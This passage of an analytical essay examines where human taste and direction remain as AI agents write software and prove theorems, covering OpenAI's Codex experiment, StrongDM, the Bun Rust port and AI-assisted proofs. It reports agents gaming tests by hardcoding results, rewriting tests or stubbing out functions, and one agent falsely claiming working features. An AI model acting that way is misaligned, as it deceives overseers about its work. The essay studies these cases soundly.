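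The same work shows that models can produce more varied answers than they normally do. When the researchers asked for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Better prompting can therefore reduce some of the sameness. But somebody still has to choose among the more varied answers, and Jiang and colleagues found that model judges' ratings matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer.

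### How well a machine can predict a person's choice

Prolific tried to predict which of two conversations a HUMAINE participant would prefer. Its predictors used everything the researchers could measure, including length, flattery and a model's ratings of quality. None was right more than about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both conversations and choose changed the result by only about one percentage point, even when the model could also see the participant's explanations of earlier choices.

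In another attempt, a model generated plausible explanations for people's choices, such as that the winning answer committed to a recommendation. But when the researchers scored new conversations for these features without revealing which answer had won, the predictions got 1.4 points worse.

The other 34% could be human taste that machines can't learn, or it could be inconsistency, like that of the Duke researchers who scored the same idea twice. Prolific plans to tell the two apart by having people repeat the same comparisons. Suppose a person facing a certain pair picks her usual favourite with probability q, independently each time. The best possible predictor would be right with probability q, and she would repeat her earlier choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never higher than q. If 66% is the true limit for predictors, people should repeat their own choices no more than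 66% of the time. If they repeat them more often, the predictors are missing something stable in people's choices.

The same arithmetic suggests that an agent could do better than premise 4 allows by averaging over a person's past choices. At q = 0.8, a perfect predictor is right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the person's own previous verdict.

Knowing who was judging didn't help Prolific's predictors either, but they had little chance to learn any one person's taste, because only 2,386 of the 23,707 participants had made five or more comparisons. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that taste is personal. Someone who directs an agent every day for months leaves a much longer record.

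### A lasting advantage or a shrinking one

Many people in the technology business say that as AI takes over the work of making things, taste is the moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. *Taste Is Not a Moat*, an engineer's essay, compares taste to what investors call alpha, a return above the market's that disappears as others discover the same strategy. A person's taste is valuable only to the extent that it beats what a model does by default, and every new model raises that default.

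The essay cites reports that consumers rated AI marketing copy above professional copywriters' work and that listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. These findings cover what ordinary consumers prefer or can detect, but Hume would want to know what experienced editors and musicians think. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* relies on evidence closer to expert judgement. Its author stopped believing that taste was safe from AI after seeing Anthropic's figures on how well models choose the next step in research.

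*Taste Is Not a Moat* also describes how to pass taste on to a machine. A model shows someone pairs of headlines or layouts and asks which she prefers and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a one-page summary for later use. She can also do a task herself while a model does it separately, and note what immediately bothers her in the model's version. A marketer might flag three drafts out of twenty and say that one is too eager, and her comment becomes a rule for the next hundred drafts.

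One reader of the essay objected that taste is a feeling that some people have and nobody can teach. Hume would have agreed that taste is a feeling but said it could still be taught. The objection is stronger against the one-page summary, which can contain only the reasons a person can put into words. Prolific's failed explanations suggest that stated reasons can fall short, though a model invented those explanations, and people may explain their own choices better.

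The two sides are often talking about different advantages. A designer may lose her advantage over competitors once everyone's software produces good layouts, and still know better than any model what she wants her product to be like. The similarity of models' output also gives defenders of human taste a better argument than the one they usually make. If every company's agent produces similar work, someone who wants something different has an advantage that grows as the models spread, at least until others copy her.

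She can also teach an agent to aim for something else, but her taste will keep changing. By the agent's hundredth joke in a style she once asked for, she may be tired of it, and the agent couldn't have learned that from her earlier answers.

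## Where people sit in agent-run software projects

By early 2026, a few software teams were letting agents write all of their code. The work those teams kept for themselves shows who supplies direction and taste in practice. Most of the accounts come from people who built the systems or sell related tools, so they are better evidence of how teams organise the work than of how well it turned out.

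### In, on and outside the loop

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, divides software work into two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, use it and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces what is needed to build the software, such as designs, code and tests. Morris expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want its results, but they can take several positions relative to the how loop.

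A person in the loop approves the agent's steps, for example by reading each change before it becomes part of the product. A person on the loop designs and tunes the harness and lets the agent do the work. A person outside the loop sees only the results.

The positions differ most when somebody dislikes what an agent made. Suppose the agent writes a login page whose error message doesn't explain what went wrong. A person in the loop corrects the message or tells the agent to correct it. A person on the loop adds a rule about error messages to the harness, so that later pages are right too. A person outside the loop complains about the page and waits for another version.

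Morris recommends working "on the loop". Agents produce code faster than people can inspect it, so someone who insists on approving every line delays the work. Leaving the agents to themselves also causes delays, because they work more slowly and get stuck more often when the code is messy.

### OpenAI's experiment

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI began a software product with a rule that no person would write any of its code. Five months later, the product had about a million lines and hundreds of users inside the company. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex wrote all of it, including the tests, the documentation and the tools for managing the project. Three engineers, and later seven, oversaw roughly 1,500 merged changes. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

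In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half he would have been ten times faster alone. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked which tool, document or check it lacked and had Codex build that first, rather than writing the missing piece themselves or telling it to try harder.

Codex lacked a way to see the product, and the engineers couldn't test every change by hand. They enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it in a browser, take screenshots and read its logs. Codex could then reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix the code and record another video of the app working. An engineer could also ask for the app to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the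 engineers slept.

Codex also didn't know what the engineers had told each other, such as a design decision made in a chat, until somebody put it in the project's files. The engineers first wrote one long file of instructions, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines listing where Codex could find everything else.

Review passed from people to agents in stages. In the early months, the engineers had to read the code closely. Later, Codex checked its own changes, had other agents review them, and revised them until they passed every review. People could review a change but didn't have to, and by the time of the interview they did most of their reviewing after changes were merged.

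The team also had to adjust how the agents reviewed code. The agent that wrote the code accepted every comment, so it never finished revising some changes. The team let it refuse or postpone suggestions, and told the reviewing agents to favour merging and leave out minor complaints. People therefore still decided how strict the reviews should be, even when they took no part in them.

Lopopolo defends these loose controls by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that they would be irresponsible in a team that produced fewer changes. Loose controls are also easier to accept for a product in testing than for one that handles a bank's payments.

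### How the team turned taste into rules

Lopopolo's team wrote some of its preferences into what it calls "taste invariants", which are automatic checks on things like naming, file length and how the program records events. When a change breaks one of these rules, the error message includes instructions for the agent to fix it. The team also fixed the order in which parts of the program may depend on each other. Lopopolo says that most companies put off such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

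Many rules began with something going wrong. In the interview, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert that goes off because the code sets no time limit on a request to another computer. He tells Codex to add the limit and to write in the project's reliability guide that every such request must have one. Agents that later write or review code read the guide. If the written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check.

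One interviewer pointed out that a rule stored this way applies everywhere, including to exceptions that nobody thought of. Lopopolo replied that the agents' instructions allow them to push back. That helps only if an agent recognises the exception, and agents are often bad at noticing what their instructions leave out, as *AM-Bench* found with missing constraints.

Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the existing code, so poor ones spread. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". The agents produced it faster than people could remove it. The team then wrote a set of "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions and not guessing the structure of incoming data. Agents now run on a schedule to find violations, grade each part of the product and propose repairs. A person can review most of these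 repairs in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

The engineers gave up part of their taste instead of encoding all of it in rules. Lopopolo admits that the code doesn't always match their stylistic preferences, and says this is fine if it is correct, maintainable and readable by later agents. The rules he describes also cover only the program's internals, where engineers have decades of practice in stating what they want, and not whether the product is pleasant to use.

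### Whether the human share is shrinking

The people on Lopopolo's team kept the jobs of deciding which work came first, turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checking whether the results were what they wanted. Codex can now take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change and should call on a person only when the work requires judgement.

This is good evidence that people still supplied direction. It fits less well with the claim that they must keep supplying taste. Lopopolo writes that the team captures human taste once and then enforces it on every line, so a single decision can govern thousands of later changes. But he also writes that review comments and users' bug reports continuously feed new taste into the system. These can both be true if each rule needs a person only once but new rules are still being added. Lopopolo doesn't say how many new rules were added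 each month, which would show whether the need for people was disappearing.

Morris describes how agents could take over even this work. They would study the results of each step and recommend changes to the harness. People would approve each recommendation at first, and later let those with good enough scores through automatically. He suspects that for common kinds of work, people may end up outside the loop.

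At OpenAI, people clearly did a smaller share of the work on each change. The total amount of human work may not have fallen, since the team more than doubled in size and Lopopolo calls its attention the one scarce resource. People also have more options to choose between when code is easy to produce.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, doubts how much the experiment proves. She points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code, and says its account lacks any verification that the product does what it should. The second criticism is a little harsh, because Codex did test the app in a browser. But this was still one agent checking another's work, and Lopopolo gives no figures for the faults that got through. He says nobody yet knows how well a program written entirely by agents stays coherent over several years.

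### Owning the outer loop

Addy Osmani, who asked the agent in his software factory prompt to leave merging to a person, would keep people responsible for the result even if agents did everything else. *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) divides the work into two loops. Agents run the inner loop, in which they investigate a problem, make a change and test it. Engineers own the outer loop, in which they choose what is worth doing, set limits, decide whether the evidence is good enough and answer for what happens. The agents give the engineers evidence such as test results and logs, and a person can then ship the change, block it, narrow it or send it back.

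In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) says engineers can read a sample of the work rather than all of it, keep records that let them reconstruct what happened, and agree who owns each part of the system. He would let a loop run without people only if its checks take few resources, run often and are hard to fake. One loop he considers safe is an agent that runs each night, repairs one known kind of flaw and proposes a single small change. He would keep people reading changes to logins or billing, where mistakes are serious and tests may not catch them.

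Osmani offers two different reasons for keeping people in charge. One concerns ability. He borrows the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's definition of taste as making good judgements where no objective metric exists yet. The word "yet" weakens this reason considerably, because somebody may later find a metric, and Osmani himself says that any advantage based on a capability decays. On this view, people stay in charge only by moving on to whatever nobody can measure yet.

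The other reason is that only people bear the consequences of a decision. An agent can merge a change, but it has no career or reputation to lose if the change turns out badly. A better model wouldn't weaken this reason, so it is a version of the claim that people ought to make the decisions even if the work doesn't need them to.

Osmani's own experience shows that this kind of ownership requires understanding a change as well as checking that it works. He once approved a feature for marking favourites after its tests passed and it looked fine in the browser. When he returned a few days later to adjust what happened on a tap, he couldn't explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step. Until then, he couldn't have told anyone why the feature he had approved was safe.

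### A team that forbids human review

StrongDM makes software that controls access to a company's systems. In July 2025, three people there founded a team to see how far agents could get without any hand-written code. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review the code. Willison (2026) remarks in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build this way.

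The agents soon found ways to cheat. If a test only checks that a function returns "true", an agent can pass it by writing a function that always returns "true". It can also rewrite the test. The team responded by putting the standard for judging the code where the agents could not access it.

1. The team describes what users do in scenarios, which are stories that run from the start of a task to its end. It often keeps them outside the code, so that the agents writing the program can't see them.
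2. Agents build working copies of the outside services that the product connects to, including Slack and Google Docs. They work from each service's public documentation, and the copy has to work with popular software written for the real service.
3. Simulated users run through the scenarios on these copies, thousands of times an hour.
4. A model judges the runs. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

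The hidden scenarios act as an outside team of testers, as Willison observes, and guard against the simplest kinds of cheating. But someone still has to decide which failures matter and what satisfaction score is high enough. If 980 out of 1,000 runs succeed, the other 20 might involve a slow page, or they might let a former employee read confidential files. The score is also only a proxy, because it is a model's estimate of what users would think.

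It is hard to say how well the approach worked. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025, but McCarthy reports no error rate and no comparison with reviewed code. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents* (Ordman, 2026) reports that Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026. The purchase is little evidence of the code's quality, because Delinea was buying a whole company and this team had three founders. The method is also expensive, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on models for each engineer. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price.

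Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a legal problem. The rule against review disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and existing regulation isn't ready for that. McCarthy's team could show a regulator its scenarios and scores, but nobody on the team could say they had read the code.

In the same month, July 2025, Dex Horthy's company HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, also stopped reading its agents' code. *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026) describes a fault that no prompt could get the agent to fix. With the site down and users angry, Horthy had to search through code he had stopped reading three months earlier. HumanLayer went back to human review.

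Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. A model gets its reward when the tests pass, a few minutes after it writes the code, while the harm from a bad design may take months to appear. Training therefore does little to discourage designs that make later changes difficult. Horthy admits that he can't prove this, because good tests of maintainability don't exist. He also has tools to sell. The models he used in 2025 were much weaker than those available by December 2026, though he thinks models have improved far less at keeping code in good order than at solving single problems.

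PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* adds that nobody can fully judge a design at the time an agent produces it, because its quality depends on what people ask for next. This is premise 3 applied to a program's internal design. PostHog, which is working on the problem itself, thinks agents would design better if they could see how customers use a product and what they complain about. It reports that agents write about 70% of its changes and that people at least skim 80% of those.

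HumanLayer's solution was to move much of the human effort to before an agent starts. For larger tasks, people now agree on what the product should do, then on the main parts of the system, then on how the code will be laid out. Small changes still go straight to the agent. Osmani points out that reading a two-hundred-line plan is much quicker than finding the same decisions in two thousand lines of finished code.

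McCarthy and Horthy started with models of the same generation and reached opposite conclusions. StrongDM's hidden scenarios may explain the difference, or its product may have been easier to test, or its problems may have come later. Neither gives the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

### When an existing program supplies the standard

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, which requires programmers to free memory that the program no longer needs. Mistakes in this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thought rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers about a year.

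In May 2026, Sumner rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at a time. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

The agents had an unusually complete standard to meet. The new program had to behave like the old one, and Bun already had a test suite that could test it in either language. On Linux alone, the suite contained more than 60,000 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner still made the main planning decisions. He chose to translate everything at once because a gradual rewrite would have needed a lot of temporary code. He also wanted the Rust to look like a direct translation of the Zig so that his team could recognise and maintain it.

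Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections.

Sumner then watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments defending awkward workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Once every test passed, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the code. He had also read much of it alongside the original.

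Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust those tests. He points out that the same test suite had missed the bugs that made Sumner want a rewrite, and argues that it therefore can't be relied on to check a million new lines that nobody has reviewed.

Part of Sumner's case still holds. Tests that miss a memory error can still show that two programs give the same answer in many situations, and Rust's compiler catches many of the errors the tests missed. Calling the code unreviewed is also too strong, although nobody could have read a million lines in 11 days. But Kelley is right that passing the tests wasn't enough, because the new version had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature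 worked while developers were testing it but broke in the finished program.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and by his count the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

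In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the rewrite if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and money to spend on models. Few new products have a test suite like that, because the decisions it would record haven't been made. Premise 3 hardly applied to Bun, since its developers had written down most of the standard over years of earlier work.

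### Failures that the checks missed

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, a social app for live music fans, mostly with a coding agent, and keeps a database of the agent's notable failures. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports 22 incidents in one week of spring 2026 and 34 in the next. In both weeks, the most common problem was that the agent said something worked and Meiklejohn found that it didn't. This happened 11 times in the first week and 16 in the second, making up 48% of all incidents.

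He worked on the loop much as Morris recommends. In those two weeks he added 52 automatic guardrails, each in response to something the agent had done. One blocks a change unless the agent has run the tests on the latest version, and another blocks colours that would break the app's dark mode. Each guardrail stopped the failure he designed it for, but the share of false claims of success barely changed.

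For example, after the agent redesigned the app's festival pages, it reported 543 passed tests and no failures, and its screenshots looked fine. When Meiklejohn opened the live site, the main image was a solid black rectangle, nothing happened when he clicked on the festival cards, and the layout didn't match the design. The agent needed five more rounds of changes, with Meiklejohn pointing out what was broken each time, to deliver what the first round was supposed to.

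His log includes only failures, so it can't show how often the agent succeeded. He also decides what is notable. The number of incidents may have risen because the agent did more work or because he was watching more closely. The models he used, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, are no longer the best available.

Noticing the worst of these faults also took little taste. Anyone who clicked on a card would have known that it was broken, and OpenAI's team had given Codex the means to click through its own app. Meiklejohn's experience is therefore better evidence of weak verification than of a lasting need for human taste, except perhaps where the layout was wrong. It also shows that adding rules isn't always enough to free a person from checking the work. Meiklejohn still had to test every feature himself after writing his rules, although engineers on Lopopolo's team had more time for other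 work after the team wrote theirs.

Armin Ronacher says in *The Coming Loop* that he, too, hasn't had much success with loops for code he cares about deeply.

In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). Of the 331 answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work that had been out of reach. Another 12.4% described new kinds of work that exist because of AI, such as directing agents, setting standards for them and building the systems they run in.

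That 12.4% comes from an open question, which people answered with whatever came to mind, so it doesn't measure the proportion of developers who direct agents. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and nearly nine in ten respondents said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit. The survey is more useful for what people said about the new work. One developer complained that AI "sort of just stops" without reliably detecting when it has finished. Another expected most engineering to involve refining the criteria for success instead of the product. A third, on a team where AI wrote more than 90% of the code, described the people as managers and a protective layer.

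Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers have to supply the missing judgment. They warn that a developer who doesn't keep learning may become a "hollow orchestrator", someone who still approves the work but can no longer follow it. One respondent worried about missing more errors as their knowledge became outdated. The survey didn't measure how common this is, because its questions were about what AI had made possible and the answers were self-reported.

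### Which layers people have left

The table shows who did the work at each layer in the three projects where agents wrote the code and nobody went back to the old way of working.

| Layer | OpenAI's experiment | StrongDM | The Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | People set the priorities | People chose what to build | Sumner decided that fewer crashes justified a rewrite |
| Specification | People wrote the acceptance criteria | Written specifications and hidden scenarios | The old program, its tests and a guide by Sumner and Claude |
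| Plan | Mostly agents, within a fixed architecture | Agents | Sumner chose the approach and agents filled in the details |
| Execution | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Verification | Agents and automatic rules | Simulated users and a model that judged the runs | The old tests and reviewing agents, with Sumner watching |
| Acceptance | Agents merged many changes and people checked the outcomes | No person read the code | Sumner merged the result |

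People no longer do any of the execution, and they do little of the detailed planning. They no longer do routine verification either, but they still choose the checks and fix them when an agent finds a way around them. Agents often decide whether to accept a change into the code, while people decide whether the product does what they wanted, sometimes only after users have it. None of the teams let agents choose the goals, and only Sumner could rely on something that already existed for most of the specification.

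Better models made some of this possible. McCarthy traces his team's approach to a version of Claude from October 2024, which he says was the first whose long runs tended to improve the code instead of accumulating errors. But the models don't fully explain the teams' success, because people with access to similar ones have had very different results. The teams that stepped back had first put their standard into a form a machine could apply, and had found checks that were easy to run and hard to cheat. They could also tolerate some mistakes, because they could correct them quickly or, like Sumner, hold back the full release. Meiklejohn had plenty of checks, but his agent could pass them without using the page it had built.

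These conditions are easiest to meet when somebody already knows what the software should do. The Bun port therefore provides almost no evidence about Steinberger's objection that full automation would cut him off from the ideas he gets by using what he builds. StrongDM's scenarios can show whether a product does what the team expects users to want, but a simulated user's requests are unlikely to include anything the team never imagined. OpenAI's product did change in response to real users, but the engineers still read the feedback and decided what to ask for next.

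## Who chooses the problems in mathematics and AI research

Sumner's agents had an old program to match, so most of the standard for the Bun port existed before they started. The standard in mathematics seems even stricter. Whether a step in a proof follows from the earlier ones doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language called Lean. Proofs therefore look like a counterexample to premise 1, that work is good or bad only by someone's standard.

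But Lean accepts a proof that 48,611 × 3 = 145,833 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. An agent could produce millions of correct theorems like this in a day, and no journal would publish any of them. Premise 1 is therefore false if "good" means correct, but much more plausible if it means worth having.

A problem's worth isn't entirely a matter of opinion. Many results in number theory assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and an agent could count them. The count helps only if those results matter to somebody, but it suggests that people needn't judge the worth of every problem. Once mathematicians care about one large problem, an agent can work out for itself which smaller theorems would help to solve it.

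### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Alpöge had chosen the problem long before Claude existed. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him as saying that as a student he secretly planned to work on it decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need.

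Alpöge also chose the initial approach. In the longer extract of his statement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had the two of them combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a toy setting, a simplified relative of the real problem. He then guided them to the right full-scale counterpart of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

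Alpöge gives mathematicians one example of what he describes as dozens of surprises. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions take the place of whole numbers. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the primes of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million.

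People disagree about how much Levent Alpöge contributed to his work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis. 听雨 (2026) reports in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* that some commenters think Claude proved the hypothesis and Alpöge only started the process. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who says that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

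In the only first-hand account, Alpöge picked the ideas and found the setting in which they would work, which contradicts the commenters. He is unlikely to have exaggerated his own part, given how much he praises Claude in the statement, though he works for the company that makes Claude. Marcus's claim about what Claude would have done without Alpöge is harder to support, because nobody has reported trying the same approach with a different guide or with none. Marcus also describes months of joint work, but the timeline in Alpöge's letter starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

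### The same problem with a guide who knew no number theory

Anthropic had tried something close to the missing comparison a few months earlier. Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

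Claude improved a result related to the hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2% by combining two earlier lines of research. It then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and check 54 papers to make sure that nobody had already proved it. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

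Sumner chose the original problem, but Claude recognised that something it had found along the way was worth keeping. This took a modest amount of research judgement, which no person had asked it to exercise. The judgement was easy in one respect, because number theorists had been raising the same percentage for decades, and anyone who knew the field would recognise a higher one as progress.

The guided attempt succeeded and the unguided one did not, which suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. However, he started later, could build on OpenAI's October result, and may have had a stronger model. Sumner's encouragement also suggests that human direction need not be insightful to help, since it contained no mathematics but seems to have helped Claude past its early doubts that it could make progress.

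### Pagano and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way. In some larger number systems, called quadratic fields, this rule can fail, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for any odd prime ℓ, the class groups of all imaginary quadratic fields contain an average of exactly 2 elements that return to the starting point when combined with themselves ℓ times. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. Google DeepMind posted the first proof of the next case, ℓ = 5, in December 2026.

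Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) relays the company's account that Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, made the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), which draws on the paper's own section about the collaboration, reports nearly the reverse of what "guidance" might suggest, namely that Pagano supplied the plan and the agents carried it out.

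1. Cogentic lowered a bound on the average that had stood since 2000, and then showed that the average doesn't grow without limit.
2. The researchers pushed for the exact value instead of stopping there. Cogentic proved that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it is 2.
3. Only then had Pagano digested enough of the argument to see the main idea behind it.
4. He turned that idea into a method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents as a direction for new work.

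Part of the idea is simple. If x is an element with 5x = 0, the obvious way to describe it leads to an equation of degree five, which is too unwieldy to count with. Cogentic introduced a second element, y = 2x. Doubling y gives 4x, which equals −x because 5x = 0. Together, 2x = y and 2y = −x lead to equations of degree three, which mathematicians know far more about. The rest of the proof, which controls the errors in the count, was harder.

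Pagano's general version quickly led to more results. The agents used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that 3 divides the class number (the size of the class group) for a positive proportion of quadratic fields. A second system, Aletheia2, improved the known bound for ℓ = 7. So Pagano contributed most after the agents had finished their first proof, by seeing how else it could be used, whereas Alpöge had contributed most before Claude pulled ahead.

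An agent needs much less taste to choose an approach if it can try many and reliably reject the failures. In Google's Cogentic, an orchestrator splits a problem into several directions but is not allowed to guess the answer or favour a route. Independent agents try the directions in parallel, and reviewing agents treat each step as wrong until it is proved. The system keeps a permanent record of every dead end and every intermediate result that survives review. A mathematician working alone needs more taste to choose well, because she might lose a year on a bad route.

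### Problems that people had already posed

On 25 November 2026, Google posted six papers on mathematics and computer science by its AI system Cogentic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no person took part beyond writing the initial prompt. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) gives a similar account, in which the system worked from the original statements of the problems.

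Those statements came from people. One paper makes progress on a conjecture about graphs that Frank Harary posed in 1964, and another on a question about communication that had seen no progress for more than a decade. The best-known pair is about breaking whole numbers into their prime factors. Engineers already have a fast method for this, but its speed depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. Cogentic found an algorithm with a proven running time of the same general kind. But a constant in the formula for that time is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical method, so the new algorithm doesn't make factoring faster on a real computer. A theorist may still think it the most important factoring result since 1992, even though an engineer has no use for it. They agree about the proof but wanted different things from it, as we would expect from premise 1.

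In the search for elliptic curves of high rank, people also supplied the method. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and another record wouldn't settle the question.

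The table sets out who made the main choices in four of these cases.

| Result | Problem | Approach | Judgement of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Lean, with mathematicians checking what the theorems say |
| Zeros on the line | Sumner set the hypothesis and Claude turned to the percentage | Claude | Subagents, Lean and mathematicians |
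| Cohen–Lenstra, ℓ = 5 | Cohen and Lenstra posed it and the researchers pushed for the exact value | Cogentic, with Pagano's general method afterwards | Reviewing agents, Lean and Pagano |
| Google's six papers | People wrote the prompts | Cogentic | Cogentic, and then outside readers |

People now play a much smaller part in the middle column. They still chose nearly all the problems, but this is partly because companies wanted to show what their systems could do, and a famous open problem makes a better demonstration than one an agent has just invented. The cases therefore give little evidence of how good an agent's own list of problems would be.

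### What Lean leaves for people to judge

Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement that someone typed in, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. If the definition of a zero contained a mistake, for example, a flawless proof could establish something else. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes running four machine checks on Alpöge's 17 million lines, one of them with a second, independently written checker. All four finished without errors. He also set out the five main theorems exactly as they stand in Lean and explained why they state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation.

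Rubinstein then tried to make the proof readable, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Two days after the announcement, his draft was 265 pages long. It deduced the hypothesis from one central inequality, which it reduced to thirteen further statements that it didn't prove. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true well before they could follow the reasons. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

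Some people think this makes the result much less valuable. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable and, above all, give people insight. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't proved the hypothesis. This goes too far, because a mathematician who needs the hypothesis for her own theorem can now rely on it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. On the day of the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, compared the Lean files with a rival human-written attempt, which was about a thousand pages long and still being checked, and planned to read the human-written one.

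McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who argues that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding for each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge expects others to simplify his own argument enormously.

A machine may do much of that too. But Lean can't check whether a proof is the "right proof" in Tao's sense, which depends partly on whether it helps somebody understand. Understanding can also lead to new results. In one small example, Pagano wanted to understand the Cohen–Lenstra proof, which was already correct, and doing so led to new theorems.

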